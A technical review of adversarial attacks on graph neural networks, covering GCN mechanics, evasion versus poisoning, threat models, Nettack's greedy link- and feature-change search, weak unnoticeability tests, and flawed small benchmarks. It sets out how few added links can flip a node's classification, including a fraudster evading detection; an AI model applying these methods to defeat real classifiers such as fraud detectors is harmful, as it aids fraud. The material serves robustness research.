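# Poisoning and Evasion of Graph Neural Networks: The Evidence Since 2018 and Whether It Holds on Large Graphs

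## What a graph neural network computes and how it can be attacked

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data arranged as a network, such as papers that cite one another or accounts that send one another money. To predict something about one member of the network, called a node, it combines that node's data with its neighbours' data. This usually improves the prediction, but it also means that someone who cannot alter an account may be able to change the prediction about it by linking to it. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) showed that a few altered links or data entries can make a GNN misclassify a chosen node, and many papers on attacks and defences followed. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the early attacks were run on graphs with fewer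 than 5,000 nodes. Social networks can have millions, and it is far from clear that the early findings apply to graphs of that size.

### The graph and the model

A graph consists of nodes and edges, or links, between pairs of nodes. For a graph with N nodes, the adjacency matrix A is an N × N table with a 1 in row u and column v if a link joins nodes u and v, and a 0 otherwise. A node's degree is the number of links it has. Each node also has a list of D numbers, called its features, and these lists are the rows of the N × D matrix X. In a citation graph, the nodes are papers, the links are citations, and the features typically record which words a paper contains. Node classification means predicting each node's class, such as a paper's topic, when only some nodes have known labels.

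The standard model for this is the graph convolutional network, or GCN. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave the two-layer version that most attack papers use:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A + I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. W⁽⁰⁾ is a table of trainable weights that turns each node's D features into a new list of numbers. Multiplying by Â then mixes each node's list with those of its neighbours. The identity matrix I links every node to itself, so the mix includes the node's own data. D̃ is a diagonal matrix of the degrees plus one. Dividing by its square root on both sides gives neighbour v a weight of 1/√((d_u + 1)(d_v + 1)) in node u's mix, where d is the degree, so a neighbour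 with few links counts for more than a hub. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The outer half of the formula mixes the lists again, W⁽¹⁾ produces one score per class, and softmax rescales the scores into probabilities. The entry Z_vc is the probability that the model assigns to class c for node v. Training adjusts the two weight tables to minimise the sum of −ln Z_vc over the labelled nodes, where c is each node's correct class.

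Since the mixing happens twice, a prediction draws on the features of nodes up to two links away and of none beyond.

Using information from a node's neighbours can make classification much more accurate. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports an accuracy of about 0.56 for an ordinary two-layer network that ignored the links and 0.80 for a two-layer GCN. Gains like this depend on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. If a paper's neighbours are mostly on the same topic, averaging over them cancels some of the noise in its own words. Under heterophily, the opposite tendency, plain averaging may make the classes harder to tell apart.

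### Transductive and inductive learning

In inductive learning, the model trains on one set of nodes and then classifies others that arrive later. In transductive learning, the test nodes are already in the training graph, with their features and links, and only their labels are missing. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, call the inductive setting more realistic but found that few papers on attacking node classification had studied it.

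A GCN computes the loss at a labelled paper from Â and X, which also contain the unlabelled papers. Training and testing use the same graph, so anyone who adds a citation to a test paper also edits the training data, even if the link is too far from any labelled paper to change the weights. Zügner and colleagues concluded that the usual test-time attack, which leaves the model's parameters fixed, is not realistic in this setting because the model has to be trained on the altered graph.

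Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, found a second problem, which arises when the model trains on the clean transductive graph and the attacker alters the graph afterwards. A defender can store the clean graph and use it for every prediction, so the alterations have no effect on accuracy and the model is "perfectly robust" without having learned anything about resisting attacks. This proof concerns an artificial defence, but Gosch and colleagues also trained a real model on Cora, a small citation graph. Its accuracy hardly changed under very heavy alterations because it had in effect memorised the answers for the clean graph. High accuracy under test-time attacks in the transductive setting therefore deserves some suspicion. Some newer work, such as *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025), avoids this setting by training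 on part of the graph and attacking nodes that the model has not seen.

### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack changes the graph after training. A poisoning attack changes it before. The US standards agency NIST (2025) draws the same line for machine learning in general, between attacks on a deployed model and attacks at the training stage. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, put both into a single formula. Write G for the clean graph, G′ for the altered one, Φ(G) for the set of alterations the attacker may make, and f_θ for a model with parameters θ. Up to a choice of sign, the attacker solves

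$$\max_{G' \in \Phi(G)} \; L_{\text{attack}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(G')\right)$$

where L_attack is large when the model errs on the nodes the attacker cares about. The two attacks differ in where θ* comes from:

$$\text{evasion: } \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(f_\theta(G)) \qquad \text{poisoning: } \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(f_\theta(G'))$$

The trained parameters θ* are fixed in evasion, but in poisoning they depend on the perturbed graph G′. Poisoning is therefore a two-level problem, in which the attacker searches over graphs and must train a new model to evaluate each candidate properly. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, describe two ways to avoid doing this for every candidate. The attacker can compute an evasion attack on a model trained on the clean graph and hope that it still works after retraining.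 Or the attacker can differentiate through the training steps to find how each link would affect the finished model's loss. The second method takes more computation and, in their experience, almost always does more harm.

Even evasion is a hard search problem, because a link is either present or absent and cannot change by a small amount. Cora-ML, a citation graph that Zügner and colleagues used, has 2,810 nodes and so about 3.9 million pairs of nodes. There are roughly 8 × 10³⁰ ways to choose five of those pairs. Some attackers therefore repeatedly pick the most damaging single change, while others treat links as if they could take any value between 0 and 1 and follow the gradient. Both methods can fail because, as Akhondzadeh and colleagues show, flipping two links together can move the loss in the opposite direction to flipping either one alone.

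### What the attacker may do, know and want

These assumptions together make up the threat model, and results under different threat models are not comparable.

The budget, usually written Δ, is the largest number of changes the attacker may make. Researchers set it as a count, a share of all edges, or a share of the target's degree. Mujkanovic and colleagues use 5% of the edges for evasion and 2.5% for poisoning when the whole test set is under attack. When a single node is under attack, they allow as many changes as it has edges. Gosch and colleagues object that a percentage of all edges can be very large relative to the number of edges at a single node. Five per cent of the 7,981 edges in Cora-ML is about 400 (they give 798 because they count each edge in both directions), and the average node there has fewer than six, so the attacker can replace the entire neighbourhood of many nodes.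 To address this, they also limit the changes around each node.

A local attack is meant to change the prediction for one node, while a global attack is meant to lower accuracy over all test nodes. Some papers call these "targeted" and "untargeted" attacks. Zügner and colleagues also separate direct attacks, which alter the target node itself, from influencer attacks, which alter only other nodes and affect the target through the network's mixing of information between neighbors. Influencer attacks more closely resemble a fraudster using a few hijacked accounts to get a different account misclassified.

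A white-box attacker knows everything, including the data and the trained parameters. A gray-box attacker, as Ngo and colleagues use the term, has the training data and labels but not the victim's parameters. A black-box attacker knows less still, but definitions vary. NIST defines the term as minimal or no knowledge of the system, perhaps with the ability to send queries, while Jin and colleagues let a black-box attacker read the full adjacency matrix and all the features. Anyone can get this information for a public citation graph, but hardly anybody outside a bank could get it for the bank's transaction network. An outsider may therefore be unable to carry out an attack that a paper's title calls "black-box".

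An attacker who doesn't know the victim model's parameters can train a surrogate model, compute the changes on it, and then apply them to the victim. Nettack, the attack of Zügner and colleagues, uses a GCN with the ReLU removed as its surrogate. Without the ReLU, the two weight matrices merge into one and the model reduces to softmax(Â²XW), which makes it quick to calculate how each possible link would change the target's score. The attack transfers if changes computed on the surrogate also work on the victim.

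An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to defeat. For example, if a defence deletes links between dissimilar nodes, an adaptive attacker only adds links between nodes similar enough to avoid deletion. A transferred attack computed on an undefended GCN would use up its budget on links that the defence deletes, making the defence look better than it is.

Finally, attackers need a measure of how close a node is to being misclassified, and most use some version of the classification margin. For node v with true class y, it is

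$$M_v = f(G)_{v,y} - \max_{c \neq y} f(G)_{v,c}$$

or in words, the model's score for the right class minus its highest score for any wrong one. A negative margin means an error. Some authors take the scores before softmax and some after.

### One added link, worked by hand

A simple example has two classes and one round of plain averaging. Each node has a score, positive if its features point to the first class and negative if they point to the second. The target belongs to the first class, and it and its two neighbours each have a score of +1.

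The model averages the target with its two neighbours, (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1, and classifies it correctly. An attacker then links the target to a node that scores −4, without changing the data of the target or its original neighbours. The average becomes (1 + 1 + 1 − 4)/4 = −0.25, and the model predicts the second class.

Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) set out the principle in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*. An added link is an extra sample in the node's average, and one sufficiently extreme sample can move a mean or a sum to any value. Real attackers have less freedom because they must find or create a node that scores −4.

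By the same arithmetic, a node with more neighbours takes more fake links to flip. If the target has d neighbours at +1 and the attacker adds k at −4, the average is (d + 1 − 4k)/(d + 1 + k), which turns negative once k exceeds (d + 1)/4. One fake link is therefore enough to flip a node with two neighbours, while a node with fifty takes thirteen. With a budget of five changes, the attacker can flip only the first node, but with a budget of half each node's degree, the attacker can flip both. How robust a graph looks can depend heavily on which budget the experimenter picked.

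A real GCN weights neighbours by degree and mixes their features twice, so the exact numbers would differ. Poisoning would also change the trained weights, and therefore the scores.

### Why an attack and a proof answer different questions

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 test nodes correctly on the clean graph, and an attacker may change five links around any one of them. For each node, either some set of five changes would flip the model's prediction or none would, but there are about 10³⁰ possible sets, too many to check.

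Suppose an attack with a budget of five changes flips the predictions for 300 of 1,000 nodes. Then at most 700 nodes are robust at this budget, and there may be fewer because the attack may have missed changes that would flip others. Suppose also that a proof, called a certificate, shows for 450 nodes that no five changes can alter the prediction. Then at least 450 nodes are robust, and the robustness of the remaining 250 is unknown. An attack therefore gives an upper bound on robustness and a proof gives a lower bound, as Mujkanovic and colleagues put it, and a stronger attack or a sharper proof narrows the gap between them.

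Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, tried to prove which nodes are safe and which are not when an attacker can change features but not links. A node's safety depends on its worst-case margin, the smallest margin that any permitted change can produce. They could not compute this margin efficiently, so they computed a guaranteed lower bound. If the bound is positive against every wrong class, the node is provably safe. They also constructed a specific change and ran it through the actual model, where a negative margin proves that the node is not safe. For some nodes, neither test was conclusive.

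A failed attack is therefore very weak evidence that a model is safe. Akhondzadeh and colleagues replaced gradients with an evolutionary search, which combines sets of link changes and keeps the most harmful. Against the same models, this search lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack, so the earlier figures were fairly loose upper bounds on accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

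Both kinds of bound also hold only for the graph, budget and model (or, for poisoning, training procedure) studied. A successful attack or a proof on Cora-ML sets no bound for a model on a payment network with ten million accounts. Conclusions about the payment network require attacks or proofs that run at that size, or a good reason to believe that whatever makes the small model fail is also present in the large one.

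## The small graphs on which most results rest

Few published attacks were tested on a graph close in size to a payment network with ten million accounts. Sun and colleagues list 64 papers, mostly from 2018 to 2020, by the common datasets they used. Of these, 42 used the citation graph Citeseer, 36 Cora, 20 PubMed, 18 PolBlogs and 8 Cora-ML. Only 19 used none of the five, and several of those were about other tasks, such as finding communities. PubMed is the largest of the five, with 19,717 nodes. Three papers used a Google+ social network with 107,614 nodes.

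The habit has lasted. When Ngo and colleagues re-evaluated attacks in 2026, three of their six graphs were Cora, Citeseer and PubMed.

### The five graphs and their versions

In the four citation graphs, the classes are paper topics. Researchers normally treat the citations as undirected edges. The usual versions of Cora and Citeseer come from a 2008 article by Sen and colleagues, and Namata and colleagues introduced PubMed, a graph of medical papers, in 2012. Cora-ML comes from a 2000 project by McCallum and colleagues to build internet portals automatically.

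Unlike the other small graphs, PolBlogs has blogs as its nodes and the links between them as its edges. Its two classes are liberal and conservative. Adamic and Glance collected it for a 2005 study of political blogs around the 2004 US election.

Attack papers often keep only a graph's largest connected component, the largest set of nodes that can all reach one another by following links. The table gives the size of each whole graph and then of this component. The average degree of a graph with N nodes and E edges is 2E/N, since each edge adds one to the degree of two nodes. Cora's component size comes from Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018), in *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*. The other component sizes come from Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*.

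| Graph | Whole graph (nodes / edges) | Largest component (nodes / edges) | Average degree | 5% of edges | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 / 5,429 | 2,485 / 5,069 | 4.1 | 253 | 1,433 | 7 |
| Cora-ML | 2,995 / 8,416 | 2,810 / 7,981 | 5.7 | 399 | 2,879 | 7 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 / 4,732 | 2,110 / 3,757 | 3.6 | 188 | 3,703 | 6 |
| PubMed | 19,717 / 44,338 | 19,717 / 44,324 | 4.5 | 2,216 | 500 | 3 |
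| PolBlogs | 1,490 / 19,025 | 1,222 / 16,714 | 27.4 | 836 | none | 2 |

The choice of version matters most for Citeseer, where the smaller version omits more than a third of the nodes. Two studies that report accuracy on Citeseer may therefore have classified quite different sets of papers. Even for the same 2,110 nodes, the edge count varies. Jin and colleagues and Shchur and colleagues give 3,668 edges instead of 3,757, probably because they cleaned the data differently.

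Some papers mix up these graphs or their versions. Ngo and colleagues list Citeseer with 3,327 nodes and 3,668 edges, which pairs the nodes of the whole graph with the edges of its largest component and gives a wrong average degree of 2.2. Zügner and Günnemann used Cora-ML but label some of the results "Cora", which is a different graph. Sun and colleagues list Reddit with 1,490 nodes, exactly as many as PolBlogs, but describe it as one of the larger datasets, so the node count looks like a copying error.

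### What 5% of the edges means

Gosch and colleagues' objection to percentage budgets applies well beyond Cora-ML. In a graph with N nodes and E links, the average node has 2E/N links, so a 5% budget of 0.05E new links is enough to double the degree of N/40 average nodes. In Cora-ML that is about 70 papers. The number of links cancels out, so the share is one node in forty on any graph, however large or dense.

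The same percentage requires more work on a larger graph, though. Changing 5% of the edges in Citeseer means forging or deleting 188 citations, which one determined person could perhaps manage. In ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 nodes and 1,166,243 edges, it means changing about 58,000. An attack that succeeds at 5% on both graphs shows that the models are similarly sensitive, but it provides little evidence about whether a real attacker could carry it out on the larger one.

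### Low degree, strong homophily, word features and few labels

The average paper in the citation graphs has between three and six links, and Ngo and colleagues argue that testing on such graphs hid how well high-degree nodes resist attack. Many real networks are much denser. *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (Platonov, Diskin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark graph of 11,758 workers on a crowdsourcing platform, with an average degree of 88. That graph has fewer nodes than PubMed, so even a small graph can have a much higher average degree than the citation graphs.

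Platonov and colleagues also describe the citation graphs as highly homophilous. The simplest measure is edge homophily, h_edge, the share of edges whose two ends have the same class. This can mislead when one class dominates. In a graph they built from a question-and-answer website, 84% of edges join users of the same class, but 97% of all users are in one class, so most edges would do this by chance. They therefore prefer adjusted homophily:

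$$h_{\text{adj}} = \frac{h_{\text{edge}} - \sum_k p_k^2}{1 - \sum_k p_k^2}, \qquad p_k = \frac{D_k}{2E}$$

D_k is the sum of the degrees of all nodes in class k. The sum of the p_k² is roughly the share of same-class edges expected if links formed without regard to class. The website's graph scores 0.02, or almost no homophily. The same correction would matter for fraud data, where fraudsters are usually a small minority.

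In the citation graphs Cora and Citeseer, the links predict labels better than the words do, so someone who tampers with the links corrupts the more informative part of the data. Shchur and colleagues compared label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the links without using the words, with an ordinary neural network that uses only the words. Label propagation was right 74.4% of the time on Cora and 67.8% on Citeseer, while the word-only network was right 58.2% and 59.1% of the time. A GCN, which uses both links and words, reached 81.5% and 71.9%.

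Links matter much more on some graphs than on others. On a graph of computer scientists linked by co-authorship, the word-only network scored 88.3% and the GCN 91.1%, so a defender who feared attacks could ignore the links and lose only about three points. On a graph of computer products that Amazon customers often bought together, the defender would lose almost 38 points. I expect the value of attacking links to vary just as widely between real applications, and the five standard graphs cover little of that range.

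The features are also unusual. In Cora and Citeseer, each feature is a 1 or a 0 for whether a paper contains a certain word, so adding a word counts as one change. Many other datasets describe each node with continuous numbers, for which "one change" has no obvious meaning. PolBlogs has no features, so researchers usually give each blog a unique identifying feature, and the GCN learns from links alone. Defences that compare the features of linked nodes cannot run on PolBlogs.

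Finally, the models are trained on few labels. Shchur and colleagues used 20 per class, which makes 140 in Cora and 60 in PubMed, or 0.3% of PubMed's nodes. Zügner and Günnemann, Jin and colleagues, and Ngo and colleagues all labelled 10% of the nodes, which would be about 1,970 in PubMed. This difference could matter a great deal for poisoning, since an attacker may find it easier to corrupt what a model learns from 60 labels than from 1,970.

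### A different split, a different winner

Results also depend on which nodes get the labels. In 2018 many papers used the same split of Cora, Citeseer and PubMed into training, validation and test nodes, which Yang and colleagues had published in 2016. Shchur and colleagues trained four models on this split and then on another random split of the same size. The models were the GCN; GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour; MoNet, which learns its own averaging filters; and a version of GraphSAGE that takes the maximum over neighbours instead of the mean. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

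| Model | Cora, standard split | Cora, other split | PubMed, standard split | PubMed, other split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 69.5 |
| GAT | 82.8 | 77.9 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| MoNet | 82.2 | 77.9 | 77.7 | 70.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

GAT ranked first on Cora with the standard split, but the GCN ranked first with the other split. The same reversal happened on Citeseer. On PubMed, the GCN fell from first place to joint last, losing 9.5 points even though no links were changed.

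Shchur and colleagues then averaged over 100 random splits, with 20 training runs on each, and most of the differences between the leading models nearly disappeared. The plain GCN did best overall, but on five of their eight datasets the second- and third-best methods came within one point of the best method.

An attack experiment is less exposed to this problem than a comparison between models, because it measures accuracy before and after the attack on the same split. A large drop is still evidence that the attack works. But if one paper's attack beats another's by two points, and each paper drew its own split, the difference may well be noise. Zügner and Günnemann repeated their attacks on five splits, which makes their results less dependent on any one split, but this practice did not become universal. *Graph as a feature* (2024) reports that splits, features and settings still commonly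 vary between papers, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is better or was just tested under a different set-up.

### Chameleon and Squirrel

Researchers often use two heterophilous graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel, to test whether results depend on homophily. Their nodes are English Wikipedia articles from December 2018, their edges are links between the articles, and their features record whether certain nouns appear. Rozemberczki and colleagues collected them to predict each article's average monthly traffic. Pei and colleagues (2020) later sorted the traffic figures into five bands to use as classes. Chameleon has 2,277 nodes and 36,101 edges, and Squirrel has 5,201 nodes and 217,073 edges, so both are far denser than the citation graphs.

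Platonov and colleagues found that 1,387 nodes in Chameleon (61%) and 2,978 in Squirrel (57%) are apparently duplicates. They counted a node as a duplicate if no links pointed to it and another node had the same monthly traffic and the same outgoing links. In Squirrel, for example, 48 nodes all have a traffic of exactly 370,193 and the same 15 neighbours. Traffic in these datasets can be any whole number up to about 850,000, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

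Copies of the same article ended up in both the training and the test data, so a model could get a test node right by recognising its neighbourhood, and models evidently did. GraphSAGE scored 74.9% on Chameleon's duplicates and 46.2% on its other nodes. When Platonov and colleagues removed the duplicates, the score of FSGNN, which had come first on both graphs, fell from 77.9% to 40.6% on Chameleon and from 68.9% to 35.9% on Squirrel.

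The matching traffic figures and the gap in accuracy are hard to explain unless the nodes are duplicates, although their word features can differ and the idea that one node in each group is the real article is a hypothesis. The new rankings are much less certain. Chameleon has only 890 nodes left after the filtering, and accuracies on it vary by three or four points between splits, which is more than the gap between many of the models. Filtering lowered the GCN's accuracy by nine points on Chameleon but not on Squirrel, where it scored 39.1% before and 39.5% after.

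The original versions remain in use. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) acknowledges the leak but still calls the original splits standard and uses them for its main results. An appendix covers the filtered graphs, and its GCN scored about 35% on both. Ngo and colleagues list Chameleon and Squirrel at their original sizes, so their tests on these two graphs probably include the duplicates. An attack that changes one link of a duplicated node may work only because the node no longer matches its copies. Attack results on the original versions are therefore not reliable evidence about heterophilous graphs in general.

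### Why the graphs stayed small

The main obstacle to using larger graphs was memory. A GCN can train on a list of existing links, but an attacker who wants to add links has to consider every unlinked pair of nodes. The early gradient-based attacks did this by computing a gradient for every entry of the full N × N adjacency matrix, where N is the number of nodes. At four bytes per entry, the matrix takes 4N² bytes, so ten times as many nodes need a hundred times the memory. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) gives this size for several graphs, including three from the Open Graph Benchmark, a collection of larger datasets.

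| Graph | Nodes | Full matrix | List of existing links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,995 | 36 MB | 0.17 MB |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 1.56 GB | 1.8 MB |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| ogbn-products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| ogbn-papers100M | 111 million | 49 PB | 32 GB |

An attack must store gradients and intermediate results as well as the matrix. Geisler and colleagues put the total for PubMed at about 20 GB, while the graphics card they used for most of their experiments had 11 GB. For papers100M, the older methods would need roughly an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. Zügner and Günnemann estimated that their attack could handle about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary card. PubMed is almost exactly that size, which helps explain why researchers often called it a large graph.

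Running time was also a problem. When Zügner and Günnemann adapted Nettack to attack a whole graph at once, it did not finish within three days on Cora-ML or even on PolBlogs, which has 1,222 nodes. Defences had similar limits, and in 2021 Geisler and colleagues knew of none that scaled much beyond PubMed.

Larger experiments were still possible. An attack that only deletes links can ignore the missing ones, and later attacks examine a sample of pairs instead of the full matrix. Convenience probably also kept the small graphs in use. Researchers need earlier results to compare a new attack with, and those results were on Cora and Citeseer. DeepRobust, the software library that Jin and colleagues released for such experiments, came with seven datasets, including all five of the standard graphs. Even Platonov and colleagues, who set out to replace flawed benchmarks, kept their new graphs between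 10,000 and 50,000 nodes because many of the models they wanted to test could not handle more.

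## Experiments that flip the prediction for one node

Two groups working in parallel published the first attacks on GNNs in 2018, both of them local. Zügner and colleagues built Nettack, which changes the links and words around one paper until a GCN misclassifies it. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced RL-S2V, which learns by trial and error which links to change and needs only the model's predictions. The two studies reported very different amounts of damage, mostly because they differed greatly in how many changes they allowed the attacker to make.

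### How Nettack chooses a change

Nettack is mainly a poisoning attack, but it does not retrain a model for every candidate change. It trains its surrogate, softmax(Â²XW), once on the clean graph and keeps the weights W fixed during the search. For a target v whose true class is y, it tries to raise

$$L(A, X) = \max_{c \neq y}\,[\hat{A}^2 X W]_{v,c} - [\hat{A}^2 X W]_{v,y}$$

This is the surrogate's classification margin with the sign reversed, so a positive value means the surrogate misclassifies the target. The softmax normalization cancels because it shifts the log-probability of every class by the same amount.

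The product XW gives each node one score per class, based only on its own words. Row v of Â² contains the weight that each node's scores carry in the prediction for the target, v. Changing a link affects only the weights, and changing a word affects only one node's scores, so Nettack can calculate the exact effect of either change on the surrogate.

Computing the effect of adding a word takes one multiplication. Adding word i to node u changes the score gap between a wrong class c and the true class y by [Â²]_vu (W_ic − W_iy), which is node u's weight in the prediction for node v times how strongly the word favours c over y.

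Links take more work. For two different nodes v and u, the weight is

$$[\hat{A}^2]_{vu} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_v \tilde{d}_u}}\left(\frac{a_{vu}}{\tilde{d}_v} + \frac{a_{vu}}{\tilde{d}_u} + \sum_k \frac{a_{vk}\,a_{ku}}{\tilde{d}_k}\right)$$

where a and d̃ are entries of A and D̃, and the sum adds up the contributions of shared neighbours. Adding or removing a link between nodes m and n changes the degrees of m and n and at most a few of these terms. Nettack therefore corrects the old weight instead of multiplying the matrices again, and the time per correction does not depend on the size of the graph. It needs to do this only for nodes within two links of the target, since all other weights are zero.

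Nettack searches greedily, scoring every permitted link change and word change, making the one with the highest score, and repeating this on the altered graph until the budget runs out. If the attacker may alter only the target node, each step on Cora-ML compares at most 2,809 link changes and 2,879 word changes, instead of changes to all 3.9 million pairs of nodes in the graph.

### The tests for unnoticeable changes

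People can spot tampering in a photograph by eye, but not in a graph of thousands of nodes, so Zügner and colleagues allowed only changes that pass two tests.

The first concerns the degree distribution, which in many real networks roughly follows a power law, with many nodes of low degree and a few hubs. Nettack fits one power law to the degrees in the clean graph, one to those in the altered graph, and one to both sets together. If l is the log-likelihood of each fit, the test statistic is

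$$\Lambda = 2\left(l_{\text{clean}} + l_{\text{altered}} - l_{\text{combined}}\right)$$

A large Λ means that two separate power laws fit much better than a shared one, which suggests tampering. The usual cutoff is about 3.84, which two samples from the same distribution would reach 5% of the time. Nettack rejects any change that brings Λ to 0.004, a cutoff that 95% of such pairs would reach. The published formula for l had a sign error, which Zügner and colleagues later corrected in the paper and the code, so the original experiments may have used a somewhat different test from the one described.

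The second test limits which words Nettack may add to a paper, though it may remove any word. The test uses a two-step random choice, first of one of the paper's original words and then of a word that appears alongside it somewhere in the dataset. Nettack may add a word only if its chance of being chosen in the second step is more than half the highest chance any word could have. Without this test, the words Nettack most often changed in neural-network papers included "david" and "efforts", while with it they included "probabilistic" and "bayesian".

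The two tests hardly weakened the attack, but they are easy to pass. In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined the degree test and three similar ones using a global attack on Cora. They generated four times as many harmful links as they needed and kept those that disturbed each test least. This cut the test scores by 64% to 100%, while the attack lost at most two percentage points of its effect. The scores also stayed near zero until the added links amounted to 5% to 12% of the original edges.

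Jo and colleagues used the conventional 5% threshold, so their figures don't apply directly to Nettack's stricter one. The underlying weakness remains under the stricter threshold, because all four tests measure the whole graph. An attack on an average Cora-ML paper changes about eight links, which is 0.1% of the total but affects most of that paper's citations.

In a Cora-ML example from *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), Nettack attacked a paper that had three links. It removed the target's link to a similar paper and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target. Nettack could also change words, but changed none. Wu and colleagues found that the attacks they studied tend to add links rather than remove them, and that changing words alone usually fails. They based a defence on the lack of shared words between linked papers.

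### Nearly every target fell

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on the largest connected components of Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs. They drew five random splits of each graph, with 10% of nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% unlabelled. In each split they chose 40 unlabelled nodes that the surrogate classified correctly: the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and 20 at random. For each target, the attacker could make two more changes than the target had links. They trained the victim ten times on the altered graph and counted how often it classified the target correctly.

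The table shows the share of correct predictions for a GCN. The gradient attack uses the gradient of the loss to pick links. The random attack links the target to random nodes of other classes.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gradient, direct | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random links to other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
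| Nettack through five neighbours | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The changes also worked on models quite unlike the surrogate. On Cora-ML, they cut the share of correct predictions from above 0.8 to 0.17 for Column Network, another neural network for graphs, and to 0.02 for DeepWalk, which represents nodes using random walks along the links and ignores the words.

The forty target nodes are not a representative sample, and Ngo and colleagues later criticised the selection rule for including too few high-degree nodes. But selecting targets by margin hardly matters for the direct attack on Cora-ML. Half of the targets were random, so if only 1% of all targets stayed correctly classified, at most about 2% of the random ones did. The attack would have flipped the prediction for almost any paper in the dataset that the surrogate classified correctly. The selection matters more for intermediate results,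 such as the 0.61 for random links, where the results for easy and hard targets could have been very different.

The budget is a bigger concern, because an attacker who can make two more changes than the target has links can always give it more new neighbours than it had old ones. An average blog in PolBlogs has 27 links, so the random attack would add 29, all to blogs of the opposite political leaning. That is probably why random links did more harm there than the gradient attack. Cora-ML has seven classes, so random links are spread over six wrong topics, and the target paper's own topic can remain the most common among its neighbours. It is also unclear whether a liberal blog should still count as liberal once most of its neighbours are conservative, a question that researchers later studied on synthetic graphs.

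Nettack often needed far fewer changes than its budget allowed. On Cora-ML, about three changes on average flipped the surrogate's prediction. When Ngo and colleagues reran Nettack on Cora with a budget of one link, it flipped 29.6% of a GCN's predictions by evasion and 33.5% by poisoning. These rates are lower than the original 99%, but a real person could plausibly arrange one added citation.

Zügner and colleagues also broke down the results by the target's degree.

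| Target's degree | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–20 | 21–100 | Over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 0.878 | 0.823 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct after Nettack | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.05 |

They concluded that high-degree nodes are slightly harder to attack. The table understates the difference because the attacker's budget grows with the node's degree. A node with three links faced five changes, while one with 100 links faced 102. The table shows that an attacker who can add many links can flip the prediction for a high-degree node, but it provides almost no evidence about what five changes would do to such a node.

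### Attacks through other nodes

A direct attack is possible only if the attacker controls the target node. A fraudster who wants to pass as an honest customer controls the target account and can link it to respectable accounts whose owners accept the connection. Someone who wants the model to misclassify another person's account needs an influencer attack.

Nettack's influencer attacks work through five nodes chosen at random from the target's neighbourhood. Changing a neighbour's words changes the information the target receives from it, and linking that neighbour to another paper brings the paper within two links of the target.

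Influencer attacks did much less damage. On Cora-ML, the share of correct predictions fell from 0.90 to 0.67, a smaller drop than random links caused when the attacker could modify the target directly. The 2019 summary by Zügner and colleagues gives 0.64 instead of 0.67. On PolBlogs, the share fell only from 0.93 to 0.86. In *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* (2020), attackers who added new nodes to the graph were also much less successful when they could not link those nodes to the target.

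Even this attacker had a lot of control on the citation graph, Cora-ML, because the average paper there has fewer than six links and five neighbours are nearly all of its neighbours. In PolBlogs, five neighbours are less than a fifth of the average blog's total, which may be part of the reason the attack mostly failed there. If so, influencer attacks that use a few hijacked accounts should be weaker still on denser networks, but two graphs are too few to establish this.

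### What the attacker had to know

In these experiments Nettack had access to every link, every word and the labels of the training nodes. To test how much of this it needed, Zügner and colleagues gave it only part of Cora-ML. They started from the target and added its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on, up to a chosen share of the graph. They trained Nettack's surrogate on this part alone, applied Nettack's changes to the full graph, and trained a GCN on the result.

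Nettack's direct attacks still did significant damage with access to only 10% of the graph, although they needed more changes than with full knowledge. Its influencer attacks needed access to about 75% of the graph.

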